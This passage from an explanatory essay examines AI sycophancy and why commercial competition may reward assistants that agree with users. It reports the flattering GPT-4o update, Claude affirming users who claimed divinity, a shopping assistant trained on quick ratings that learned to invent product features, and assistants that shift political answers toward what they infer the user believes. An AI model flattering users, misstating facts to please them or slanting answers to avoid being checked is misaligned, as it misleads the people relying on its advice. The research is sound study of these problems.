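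An assistant can also become more agreeable without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question, undeserved agreement rose by an average of 7 points across 14 models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. An adviser that remembers what a user values may therefore be more inclined to agree with them.

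### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released and then withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update to its GPT-4o model reached users on April 24 and 25. It also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

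The automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI sided with the users and released the update. By Sunday, April 27, it had seen enough to change its mind. It added corrective instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

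The episode is good evidence that people's approval in a brief test can lead a company to release a worse adviser. It is weaker evidence about the effect of thumbs ratings, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. User feedback also contributed to the withdrawal, which fits the earlier suggestion that people get about as much validation from assistants as they want and notice when they get a lot more.

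OpenAI has since committed to testing for sycophancy and to blocking releases over problems with a model's behavior, even when user tests look good. But Ruth's blunt adviser would still pass sycophancy tests, even though it never challenges the idea that dogs should come first.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Some people later campaigned to keep GPT-4o. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT when GPT-5 launched in August 2025, brought it back after users objected, and retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign on X for *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*.

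Many campaigners missed GPT-4o's warmth. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that they called its successors "cold" and "robotic", and described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared it to "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. But only 27 percent of the 1,482 posts sampled in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) expressed this kind of attachment. Other users had built their work around the model, or objected to a company taking away a tool they paid for.

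The campaign shows that some people want a particular kind of assistant enough to organize for it. It also suggests that companies may find it hard to make an assistant less agreeable once people are attached to it. Earlier assistants helped form the expectations of the people whose ratings shape assistants today. The campaign doesn't show that its supporters wanted flattery, since the version they defended was not the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April. Counting posts also can't show how many users felt the same way.

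### Approval first, regret later

In an ordinary conversation, a thumbs-up records how someone feels about advice before they have acted on it. Mrinank Sharma, who led the 2023 research on sycophancy, also led *Who's in Charge?*, which compares such ratings with signs of later regret. Sharma and colleagues used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

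A conversation counted as a risk to someone's value judgments if the person handed moral decisions over to the AI. Anthropic estimates that about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases and about 1 in 70 were mild ones. In the moderate and severe cases, people very often asked for a verdict, such as "am I wrong?", and seldom disputed the answer. Most often they wanted a judgment of someone else in their lives. For example, Claude might call a partner toxic after hearing only one side.

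People do ask AI for moral judgments, but these judgments apply values that the user and the AI both take for granted, such as honesty or kindness between partners. Not all of them are sycophantic, and even a firm "yes, you were wrong" could count as a risk if the user had stopped thinking for herself.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting users' beliefs, value judgments or actions received more approval than average for each type of distortion. Where there were signs that the harm had happened, approval was well below average if people had made value judgments or taken actions that didn't reflect their own values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, and regretted it at once. But approval was still above average where people had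 come to hold false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

The reversal is less striking than it appears. The researchers identified many of the harmful cases by looking for expressions of regret, and people who say they regret following advice will naturally rate it badly. The reversal also comes from comparing different conversations rather than tracking how one person's opinion changed. And people who rate conversations may not be typical users.

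The preference model that Anthropic trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless answers was more neutral than the raw ratings. On 360 test conversations designed to invite these problems, selecting the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common potentially distorting answers were. So a company can filter out some of its users' bias, though here the filtering didn't produce a preference for the better answers.

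Training against these risks could make assistants less willing to challenge users' values. In those tests, an answer passed if it refused to give a verdict or directed users back to their own values. If Ruth asked whether dogs should come first, an assistant trained to that standard might only ask what matters most to her. She would not adopt Claude's values by mistake, but she might not hear the best argument against her own.

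### When to ask for a rating

When people approve of advice at first but regret it later, one remedy is to collect their ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a simulated shopping assistant. Only the assistant could see the details of three products, so customers had to rely on what it told them. In the main experiments, another AI played the customers and rated the conversations.

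Training on ratings given straight after the conversation made customers more satisfied but their purchases worse. The assistant learned to claim that products had features they lacked, for example that a television had the high resolution the customer had asked for. When raters saw a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating, both satisfaction and the quality of purchases rose. Liang and colleagues also found benefits from this method in a study with human participants.

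The delay works because a customer who has opened the box no longer depends on the assistant's description. It would also help with much of the advice Ruth gets, since a month after selling the donated van she can judge whether selling it was wise. It would help less when users never discover that a belief is false, which is why the people in Sharma and colleagues' study kept approving of the conversations that had misled them.

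Advice about which goals to pursue is even harder to evaluate, because the adviser may have shaped the values Ruth later uses to judge it. A later rating can usefully show that she regrets a change or that she still accepts an argument after a year's thought, but it can't show whether an argument she never heard would have changed her mind.

Late ratings are also harder to use, because fewer people will answer and those who do may not remember which advice made the difference.

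### Flattery or respect for a person's faith

Anthropic's April 2026 study of personal guidance used an automatic classifier to measure how often Claude was sycophantic in ordinary use. It found sycophancy in 9 percent of conversations where people asked what they should do. The rate was 25 percent when they asked about relationships and 38 percent when they asked about spirituality.

More of the sycophantic conversations were about relationships than about any other topic, and Anthropic could partly explain why. People disputed Claude's answers in 21 percent of conversations about relationships, compared with 15 percent of others, and Claude was sycophantic 18 percent of the time when they did and 9 percent when they didn't. People also told Claude only one side of the story. Some wanted it to agree that a partner was to blame, and others wanted it to read romantic interest into ordinary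 friendliness.

The figure for spirituality is harder to interpret. Suppose a woman asks what her religion teaches about mourning and how she should observe it. An adviser that answers within her religion, without asking whether God exists, is helping her with constrained reflection. The classifier might still mark the adviser down, because willingness to push back was one of its criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by labeling claims based on faith or moral values separately from claims that evidence has refuted.

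Some spiritual conversations clearly involve flattery or worse. In a few of the severe cases in *Who's in Charge?*, Claude agreed with users who claimed to be prophets or divine beings. No mainstream religion requires an adviser to accept such a claim from a stranger, and believing it could seriously harm the user.

One way to tell respect from flattery is whether the adviser brings up parts of a person's faith that she would rather not hear. Suppose she wants to cut off her brother and asks whether her religion allows it. A respectful adviser would mention what the religion teaches about both forgiveness and protecting oneself, while a flatterer would mention only the teachings that suit her. Neither challenges her faith, but the respectful adviser gives her a reason to change her plans. Another test is whether the adviser states the same facts to everyone. It can explain what a tarot card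 means to people who read tarot, but it shouldn't tell a believer that the cards predict her future and a skeptic that they can't.

Anthropic's published figures don't separate these cases, so the 38 percent probably mixes flattery with legitimate help. Reducing that figure to zero might make Claude a worse adviser to religious people without making it more likely to question their faith.

Anthropic chose to work on relationships first. It wrote artificial conversations based on the ways people had pressed Claude to agree, had Claude produce two answers to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade them against the company's constitution. It then tested the new models by having them continue the openings of real conversations in which older versions had been sycophantic. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and less often in other kinds of guidance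 too. In one conversation, a user asked whether her text messages were clingy. The older Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer when she objected. Opus 4.7 told her that the messages were fine but that she had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. It says sycophancy has been declining from one generation of Claude to the next, but Conlon and Schwardmann tested 102 models from many companies and found no trend since 2024.

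This retraining used a written standard for grading instead of users' approval, so a company can train an assistant to be franker than its users' ratings would make it. Anthropic's standard includes honesty and respect for the user's autonomy. Another company could write a standard that also rewards raising hard questions about a person's goals, if it was willing to risk lower ratings and losing some customers.

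## What competing AI companies would supply

A company that trained its assistant to question people's goals might lose customers to a rival that didn't. It might also win some, since a fifth to a quarter of people in one experiment preferred the AI that pointed out flaws in their reasoning. Economists have studied a similar choice for newspapers, and researchers have begun to study it for AI. Most of their evidence is about political facts and policy opinions, though some is about abortion and religion, which involve people's deeper values.

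### News for people who like to be right

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005) show in *The Market for News* that competition doesn't necessarily make newspapers more accurate. They assume that readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed and that papers can slant a story without printing anything false, by choosing which facts, experts and pictures to include. If unemployment rises from 6.1 to 6.3 percent, one paper can print "Recession Fears Grow" above a photograph of a line for benefits, while another prints "Turnaround in Sight" beside a photograph of a smiling stock market strategist.

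In their model, a reader's satisfaction with a paper is

U = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − P

where ū is the basic value of reading the news and P is the price. The paper reports n, the reader already believes b, and the slant s is the gap between the report and the evidence. So χ measures how much she dislikes slant, and φ how much she dislikes being contradicted. Readers whose φ is zero only want information, and papers that serve them don't slant at all.

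Suppose the newspapers in Ruth's town report on how well her shelter is run, on a scale where −1 is terrible, 0 is average and 1 is superb. The evidence supports a score of 0, everyone in town believes the score is 1, and χ and φ both equal 1. An accurate report lowers each reader's satisfaction by 1 point because it contradicts her belief. A report of 1 also lowers it by 1 point because it is slanted. A report of 0.5 lowers it by only half a point, so a newspaper with no rivals reports 0.5.

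A second newspaper doesn't reduce the slant. If it printed the truth, readers would stay with the first, so it also reports 0.5. The two newspapers compete by cutting their prices, so the town pays less for the same slanted news.

When readers disagree, competing newspapers slant their reports in opposite directions. Suppose the townspeople's beliefs are spread evenly from −1 to 1. A single newspaper that wants to sell to everyone reports 0, which happens to be accurate. Two newspapers report −0.75 and 0.75. Even the shelter's greatest admirers would find 0.75 too extreme and would be happiest with 0.5. The newspapers go that far because the more alike they are, the harder they have to compete on price.

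If one paper leaves out the bad news about the shelter and the other leaves out the good, someone who reads both can still learn the truth. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that disagreement among readers improves accuracy more than competition does. But where everyone shares a belief, there is no opposing paper to read. If the same holds for moral views, a market would do least to correct the mistakes that nearly everyone makes, which may be where people most need a wiser adviser.

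### An audience of one

A newspaper prints the same story for all its readers, but an assistant can give each user a different answer. The result for a town where everyone agrees therefore applies to each user separately. The table uses the same numbers as before, so an accurate report would always be 0.

| What the user believes | One newspaper | The nearer of two newspapers | An assistant that adapts to her |
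|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

By this measure, adaptive assistants are better than two competing papers. Every user gets less slant, and people with moderate views get very little. But Ruth, who believes 1, can no longer correct the slant by getting a second opinion, because another company's assistant will also adapt to her and report 0.5. She could consult five assistants and take their agreement as strong confirmation. To hear the other side, she would have to hide her opinion or ask for the case against it.

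The model concerns facts and assumes that readers dislike slant to some degree. Extending it to ultimate values is speculative, but the result is discouraging. Ruth would find it hard to tell a slanted argument from a fair one about whether dogs should come first, so the company would have little reason to avoid slant. If χ were 0.1 rather than 1, an adaptive assistant would move about nine-tenths of the way to what she already believed, instead of halfway.

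Knowing about the slant only partly helps users. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off its user feels. Users who understand this can discount the predictable slant, as some participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment may have done. They still learn less than they would from an unslanted answer, because the AI's answers depend less on the facts.

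### When users check only the surprises

A company may gain from sycophancy even if no user enjoys being agreed with. In *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, Cheng and Reshidi (2026) consider a company that advertises how reliable its assistant is, perhaps based on its performance in mathematics. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant about stray dogs. She doesn't know whether it is equally reliable on that subject, and the company wants her to believe it is.

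Without any checking, the company would do better to exaggerate how far the evidence departs from Ruth's view than to agree with her. Suppose she expects a neutering program to reduce the number of strays by 20 percent, and new evidence suggests 60. A very reliable assistant gives the evidence a weight of 0.97 and answers 59 percent. A less reliable one should give its evidence less weight, say 0.3, and answer 32. An answer far from Ruth's expectation is therefore a sign of reliability, so if nobody checks, the company does best to make its less reliable assistant answer about 42 instead of 32. If Ruth checked every answer, the exaggeration would shrink to less than one percentage point but would not disappear.

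This differs from the earlier argument that agreement makes a source look accurate. Gentzkow and Shapiro's news outlets choose between two answers, and a reliable outlet usually chooses the one that is more likely to begin with. Cheng and Reshidi's assistant gives an estimate, which can be more or less bold. "Should dogs come first?" looks more like a choice between two answers, so agreement may still be the better way to seem reliable on such questions.

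The direction changes if Ruth checks mainly the answers that surprise her. This could be sensible, for instance if people will blame her for a mistake only when it led her to change her plans. A check usually counts against the weaker assistant, because its answers tend to be further from the truth. The company therefore gains by keeping answers close to what she expects, because she is unlikely to check those. In Cheng and Reshidi's main example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to 25 percent for a very surprising one. The company's best strategy is then to shift about 85 percent of its answers toward the user's expectations and exaggerate the rest.

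If the model is right, a company that stopped rewarding agreement in training would still have a reason to want its assistant to agree with users. More checking wouldn't make the assistant honest either, since someone who checked all answers at the same rate would get exaggeration instead of flattery. Reliability does help, because in the model the sycophancy disappears as the assistant's performance on a subject approaches what the company advertises.

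Cheng and Reshidi describe what would be profitable, without showing that any company has done it. They also assume that a check reveals the truth, but no check can establish for Ruth whether dogs should come first. She might ask her friends instead, and would be more likely to if the assistant advised her to leave the shelter than if it told her to carry on. If her friends share her values, they will side with her against the assistant. Their opinions would show only whether the advice was conventional, but a company that anticipated this reaction would still have the same reason to avoid surprising her.

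### Choosing an assistant by its politics

When people can choose between assistants with different political leanings, many choose one that leans their way. In an experiment reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 293 Americans chose one of two chatbots to check eight news headlines. Participants saw examples of the outlets each chatbot would consult, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, but no liberal or conservative labels. Of the liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, and 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

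More than a third of conservatives and three-quarters of moderates chose the left-leaning chatbot, so politics wasn't the only influence on people's choices. They may have thought its sources were more reliable. The chatbot was slightly more accurate, though participants couldn't have known this when they chose.

People who prefer a chatbot that shares their politics can still learn from one that doesn't. In a separate experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people use both. When a chatbot confirmed a true headline, people's trust in the headline rose by an average of 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and the chatbot's politics made little difference. But people also believed the chatbots when they were wrong. When one called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points.

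Party also predicts which of the leading AI assistants people choose. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) draws on the team's earlier experiment, in which 1,884 Americans judged answers from four AI systems and later picked one to use. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, made by Elon Musk's xAI, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The gap was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 in a later one, even though the later one paid people for accurate answers.

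Seventy-one percent returned to a system they had preferred before, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. The rate works out to about 65 percent when neutral labels hid the brands and 77 percent when people could see them. People may have returned because they judged the same system best both times, not necessarily out of loyalty or bias.

### How audiences could pull assistants apart

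An assistant could develop a political slant without anyone at the company choosing one. If most of its users are Democrats and it learns from their ratings, its answers may drift toward what Democrats like, which could attract more Democrats.

Törnberg and colleagues tested the middle step of this process. They trained two copies of the same model on ratings from invented users, 90 percent of whom were Democrats for one copy and 90 percent Republicans for the other. They then asked both copies 160 new survey questions on which the parties differ sharply. The copies disagreed on 12, 21 or 41 percent of the questions, depending on the model, and their disagreements followed party lines on average. With one model, the copies diverged almost as much on subjects that the researchers had left out of the training.

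The experiment shows that this could happen, but it gives little evidence of how much is happening now. The ratings came from invented users, who always favored whichever available answer was most popular in their party. A 90 to 10 split is also much more extreme than the sorting in the experiment on model choice. If two equally popular assistants had a 20-point gap between the parties, each would have an audience split roughly 60 to 40. With weaker training, the copies disagreed on only 3 or 4 percent of questions. Some of the disagreement may also have been random, because the researchers had no comparison pair trained on the same mix of users.

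A company can prevent much of the drift by combining its users' ratings before training. In one small model, Törnberg and colleagues reduced disagreement between the copies from 32 to 4 percent by mixing in ratings from the general population, though they ran each version only once. Combining ratings is harder if Democrats and Republicans use different companies' assistants. The companies would then have to share data or agree on a common standard, and each would have commercial reasons not to.

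Törnberg and colleagues also simulated 5,000 users choosing among four assistants that learned from their ratings. Small differences between the assistants grew if users cared enough about political fit and the assistants responded strongly enough to ratings, but otherwise faded. Nobody has yet shown that people notice the differences such training creates and choose assistants because of them.

### What assistants do with a user's politics

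Assistants adapt to what users reveal about their politics, though not uniformly. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026), six leading models answered 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. By default, 70 to 77 percent of their answers were closer to Democrats' answers than to Republicans'. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 percent. Calling the user a progressive Democrat raised it to between 85 and 93 percent.

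The second change was smaller partly because there was less room for it. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the user wanted to hear. Even when the user had revealed nothing, 75 percent of the models' guesses were the answer Democrats favor. The models' apparently fixed political leaning may therefore be partly a guess about who is asking.

A model has to pick an answer to a survey question, but it can decline to answer in ordinary conversation. Timoneda (2026) ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems for *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. In some, the user revealed a view on abortion over several turns and then asked whether it should be legal. The table shows how the systems answered, on a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

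| System | Share of answers that took no position | Average position, across users with different views |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.8 to 8.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.1 to 8.2 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.7 to 8.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.1 to 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate |
| Gemma 4 | 100% | None |

Every system that took positions moved toward the user's view to some extent. Claude took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. The ranges for DeepSeek, Mistral and Grok are less certain than the range for GPT because they come from the minority of answers that took a position.

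All six systems also readily adapted to the user's view on pineapple on pizza. But five of the six kept the same position on climate change and the morality of Nazism whatever the user thought. Timoneda therefore argues that assistants could take sides on abortion, and that those that avoid doing so behave that way because their developers chose it.

These results give less reason to worry about second opinions than the market model does. A strong opponent of abortion who consulted all six systems would get support from some, a compromise from GPT, and a fairly liberal answer from Mistral when it answered at all. Timoneda's category of answers that take no position includes those that describe both sides without endorsing either, and such an answer may still give her a better argument against her view than she has heard before.

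Stored memories can have similar effects. Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, asked six models about the 2026 American midterm elections, giving them identical search results but different notes about the user. The models cited more right-leaning sources when a note described the user as a Republican or as distrustful of mainstream media. The note about distrust also raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 percentage points. This can happen without the user mentioning her politics, so she may not think to correct for it.

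### Assistants for believers

Some companies sell assistants that work within a particular faith. Bible Chat's founder describes it as a kind of mental health tool for Christians. It had about 5 million monthly users in June 2025, according to Tech.eu's *How Romanian startup Bible Chat turned Christian AI into a global phenomenon* (2025). Magisterium AI answers questions about Catholicism from 27,000 church-related documents. Its maker claimed it had up to 100,000 monthly users, according to The Washington Post's *A Catholic AI app promises answers for the faithful. Can it succeed?* (2025). Text With Jesus, which lets people exchange messages with biblical figures, has drawn thousands of users, according to FOX Business' *Text With Jesus app draws thousands*. Muslims can use Deen Buddy, and there is also an AI Buddha.

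The first two figures come from the companies themselves. Even if they are accurate, these products have far fewer users than general assistants, since OpenAI and Google each report more than 900 million. The products do show that some people will seek out advice that takes their faith as given, but not that those people refuse other advice. The creator of Text With Jesus says most people came to it out of curiosity, and someone who uses Bible Chat may also ask ChatGPT about religion.

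An assistant tied to a church's documents is less free to please a believer than one that adapts to his wishes, because the documents may contain teachings he would rather not hear. Commercial pressure could still weaken this constraint. FOX 10 Phoenix's *'Text With Jesus' AI chatbot app grows rapidly despite blasphemy criticism* quotes one Christian critic, James Spencer, who thought the app's Jesus mainly offered answers "palatable to the itching ears of 21st century users".

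Demand for political assistants is harder to measure. Timoneda notes that xAI's leaders presented Grok as an alternative to assistants they considered too "woke", but usage figures can't show how many people chose it for that reason. Companies could also offer several models with different politics. Andrew Hall, a political scientist quoted by Stanford Graduate School of Business, likes that people would feel less coerced if they had a choice, but he wonders whether it is good for them to choose an AI that tells them only what they already believe.

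### What might push companies the other way

Customers who need correct answers are one source of pressure on AI companies to be accurate. A business that uses an assistant to write contracts or software will often find out when it is wrong, and may switch to a more accurate rival. Such a business has little preference for answers that confirm its beliefs, so its φ in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model is close to zero. Developers often sell much the same model to businesses and the public, so ordinary users may benefit too. But paying individuals for accuracy may have less effect, since political party still predicted which system people chose when they earned money for correct answers. Businesses also want help reaching the goals they already have. Ruth's shelter might buy an assistant to find homes for more dogs, but it would have no reason to pay for one that asked whether the shelter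 should exist.

Reputation also gives companies a reason to avoid obvious flattery. OpenAI, for example, had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o that flattered users. But concern for reputation may also discourage companies from letting their assistants challenge users' values. Timoneda points out that people can quote a direct answer about abortion as the company's own position. Declining to answer avoids that risk and keeps the assistant from telling different users different things, but it also makes the assistant less helpful. A company could expect a scandal if its assistant told millions of religious users that their faith was a mistake, but no news coverage if the assistant never raised the subject.

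A company might instead look for answers that people on both sides accept. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral answer as one whose approval from the two sides is as high and as equal as possible. In the study, 7,434 Americans rated AI answers on 20 value-laden issues, such as abortion and gun control. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. The most successful type gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On average, its approval was less than 10 percent below that of an answer that simply took the participant's side.

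For questions of value, this is the most encouraging counterforce, because people approved of answers that included a case against their own position. A company that wanted to serve everyone could offer such answers without displeasing its users much. Still, each participant read only one answer per issue and never had to choose between a balanced assistant and a partisan one. One paragraph for the other side is also only a mild challenge. And an answer that has to satisfy both sides can't correct a mistake that both make. If people on each side of a debate about animal shelters thought dogs mattered more than pigs, they would probably prefer an answer based on the same assumption.

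AI companies can write stricter rules for an assistant than their customers demand. Both OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude say the assistant should not flatter users or agree with them merely to please. The Model Spec's section on politics includes the headings "Don't have an agenda" and "No topic is off limits", and Anthropic publishes scores for how evenly its models treat opposing political views. Timoneda notes that neither the Model Spec nor Anthropic's post about those scores explains how to treat a user whose politics the assistant has inferred. GPT's answers on abortion still changed with the user's politics, and Claude took positions far more often with strong conservatives than with anyone else.

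Companies can also change their assistants' behavior between versions. xAI's Grok 3 accommodated both liberals and conservatives on abortion, but Grok 4.3 accommodated only conservatives. If a company publishes a rule for its assistant's behavior, outsiders can at least compare such changes with it.

Rules against sycophancy apply mainly when a user has said something that deserves disagreement. They discourage an assistant from giving Ruth a reassuring answer it can't support when she asks whether dogs should come first, but they don't require it to raise the question if she never asks.

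## How a capable adviser can supply rationalizations

Suppose Ruth does ask whether dogs should come first, and hopes to hear that they should. An adviser that knows more moral philosophy than anyone alive could give her the strongest arguments both for and against her priorities, and she might accept the ones in favor mainly because she wanted to. A more capable adviser could therefore give her better excuses. The relevant research is mostly about politics, number puzzles and people's opinions of themselves. In a few experiments, philosophers judged moral dilemmas, but without AI.

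### The need for a good excuse

The psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people can't believe something just because they want to. Someone who hopes to reach a particular conclusion tries to build a case "that would persuade a dispassionate observer", and gives up the conclusion if she can't. She searches her memory for support and misses much of what doesn't help her case. Because she doesn't notice that the search was lopsided, she feels objective.

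In one series of experiments, researchers led students to think that either introversion or extraversion helps people succeed academically. Those who came to favor introversion recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them faster. They also rated themselves as less extraverted. But outgoing students still rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than shy students did, whichever trait seemed desirable. In another experiment, people who had endorsed a law limiting free speech opposed it less than others but still opposed it.

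People can more easily justify the conclusion they want when the terms are vague. They are more likely to rate themselves above average on a trait they can define to suit themselves than on a clear-cut one, and less likely to do so once researchers fix the definition. Moral words such as "loyal" and "deserving" leave similar room for interpretation. Kunda's theory is that people move toward a view they want only as far as they can find arguments for it, but she admitted that the case for this was "by no means ironclad". People might instead stop partway because they also want to keep their old view.

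If a shortage of good arguments limits what people can believe, an adviser that easily supplies many arguments will loosen that limit. Suppose any one argument for putting dogs first has a 10 percent chance of seeming good enough to Ruth. If she thinks of three herself, the chance that at least one succeeds is 27 percent. If an adviser gives her thirty, the chance is 96 percent. These figures are invented, and the real gain would be smaller, because when one argument for a hopeless conclusion fails, the others tend to fail too. The gain would probably be largest on questions where each side has many respectable arguments, as in much of ethics.

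### Clever people and their reasons

*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and receives a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She keeps it, telling herself that a man who can't count change shouldn't sell newspapers, that last week's papers were wet, and that nearly everyone would do the same.

They suggest two tests for this kind of reasoning. The first is whether Dana would have been just as sure without these reasons. She would, since she would have found others. The second is whether she would have thought the reasons good enough if she hadn't wanted the money. She wouldn't, since she would have condemned anyone else who kept it. Today's assistants may already help with such excuses. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than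 people did, even when the actions involved deception or breaking the law.

In a 2018 blog post, Schwitzgebel and Ellis compare rationalization to crime, since both need a motive and an opportunity. Ethics provides plenty of each, because people care about the answers, no measurement will prove them wrong, and they have to judge for themselves how much each consideration matters.

An experiment on college admissions shows how people can adjust those judgments without stating anything false. Participants who scored high on a measure of racial prejudice rated Black applicants lower than white ones. They tended to say that test scores mattered more when a Black applicant had good grades but mediocre test scores, and that grades mattered more when the strengths were reversed. Ruth could do something similar with moral principles. She might appeal to suffering when someone asks why she gives to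 dogs and not to an art museum, and to companionship when someone mentions pigs.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis doubt that better reasoners rationalize less. They cite a review that found the tendency to favor one's own side largely unrelated to intelligence. In two of Schwitzgebel's experiments, the order of a series of moral dilemmas affected professional philosophers' verdicts as much as other people's. The philosophers were also at least as likely as others to then endorse general principles that fit those verdicts.

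But there is little sign that expertise makes people rationalize more. If ethicists used their skills to excuse their own habits, their moral opinions should match their behavior more closely than other professors' do. Schwitzgebel and a colleague tested this and found no such difference. Ruth would also be relying on an adviser's skill rather than her own, and these experiments don't show whether that has the same effect.

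Some convictions may not need arguments. In studies by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, people read about a brother and sister who have sex once, using two kinds of contraception, and come to no harm. Most judged it wrong. When the interviewer rebutted one reason, they offered another, until some said they couldn't explain it but just knew. Psychologists dispute what these results mean. If Haidt is right, Kunda's limit doesn't apply to such judgments, and people would hold them with or without an adviser. An adviser could still make a difference by supplying more reasons, because a few people may start to doubt their judgment when they run out.

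A capable adviser also makes a person harder to correct, because it can always supply another argument. If loyalty isn't really why Ruth puts dogs first, refuting the argument from loyalty won't change her mind. She will ask the adviser for a different argument.

Still, people sometimes accept arguments they would rather reject. Schwitzgebel and Ellis mention philosophers whom Peter Singer persuaded that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, though most of these philosophers had presumably hoped to keep eating in restaurants without feeling guilty.

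### Excuses made to order

In *The marketplace of rationalizations* (2022), the philosopher Daniel Williams suggests that people often rely on others to justify their beliefs. Many people want reasons to believe that their nation is just or that their party deserves power, and writers and broadcasters can earn money or admiration by supplying them. Williams compares these producers to defense lawyers. They can do this without lying, by choosing what to report. For instance, newspapers with mostly Democratic readers cover Republican scandals more than newspapers with Republican readers do, and the reverse is true of Democratic scandals.

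Readers in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model simply enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, whereas Williams's consumers need something they can take for evidence. An argument they recognize as false is useless to them, so they have a reason to prefer the most capable supplier.

Williams presents the theory as speculative and applies it mainly to politics. One observation in its favor is that Republican voters largely accepted their party's reversals on trade and foreign policy under Donald Trump, while conservative media kept supplying reasons why Democrats were a threat. People kept the views they wanted to hold, but gave up others that they merely happened to hold. Ruth might likewise change her mind about kennels easily, but keep looking for reasons to think that her ten years at the shelter were well spent.

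This market has been limited because good rationalizations are hard to produce and producers can make a living only from beliefs that many people want to hold. So someone who wants to think he has no drug problem has to find his own reasons. Williams notes an exception for the very powerful, because an authoritarian ruler can reward people for justifying whatever he prefers. A capable AI could remove both limits, because it can write one user a skilled defense of a belief that nobody else cares about, and do it in seconds. This gives Ruth a service that once took many flatterers to provide.

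### Ten considerations

Whether such a service misleads Ruth depends on what she thinks she is getting. Suppose ten considerations bear on whether dogs should come first, five on each side. Each doubles the odds for its side, so they cancel out, and someone who heard all ten would be 50 percent sure. Ruth's adviser knows all ten but tells her only the five that favor dogs, all of which are sound.

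Suppose an adviser gives a user five points in favor of an answer. If she starts at even odds and takes the points for a fair sample, each one doubles her odds that the answer is right, to 2 to 1 after the first, 8 to 1 after three, and 32 to 1 after five. If she knows that the adviser reports only favorable points, and would have found five whether or not the answer was right, she learns nothing from them about whether it is right.

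The table also includes a user who is 90 percent sure that the adviser is fair but suspects it may be one-sided. The table assumes that each point from a fair adviser has a two-thirds chance of favoring dogs if dogs should come first, and a one-third chance if they shouldn't.

| Favorable points heard | Sure the adviser is fair | 90 percent sure it is fair | Knows it is one-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
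| 1 | 67% | 64% | 50% |
| 3 | 89% | 73% | 50% |
| 5 | 97% | 68% | 50% |

An adviser's ability to find more favorable points harms only users who don't know how it chooses them. A trusting user would be 67 percent confident after hearing one such point and 97 percent confident after hearing five.

Even slight suspicion helps the user a great deal. The wary user's confidence falls between the third point and the fifth, because a fair adviser would seldom find five points in a row in favor of dogs. An adviser that occasionally mentioned a point against dogs would arouse less suspicion and could mislead her for longer.

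### Misled without wanting to be

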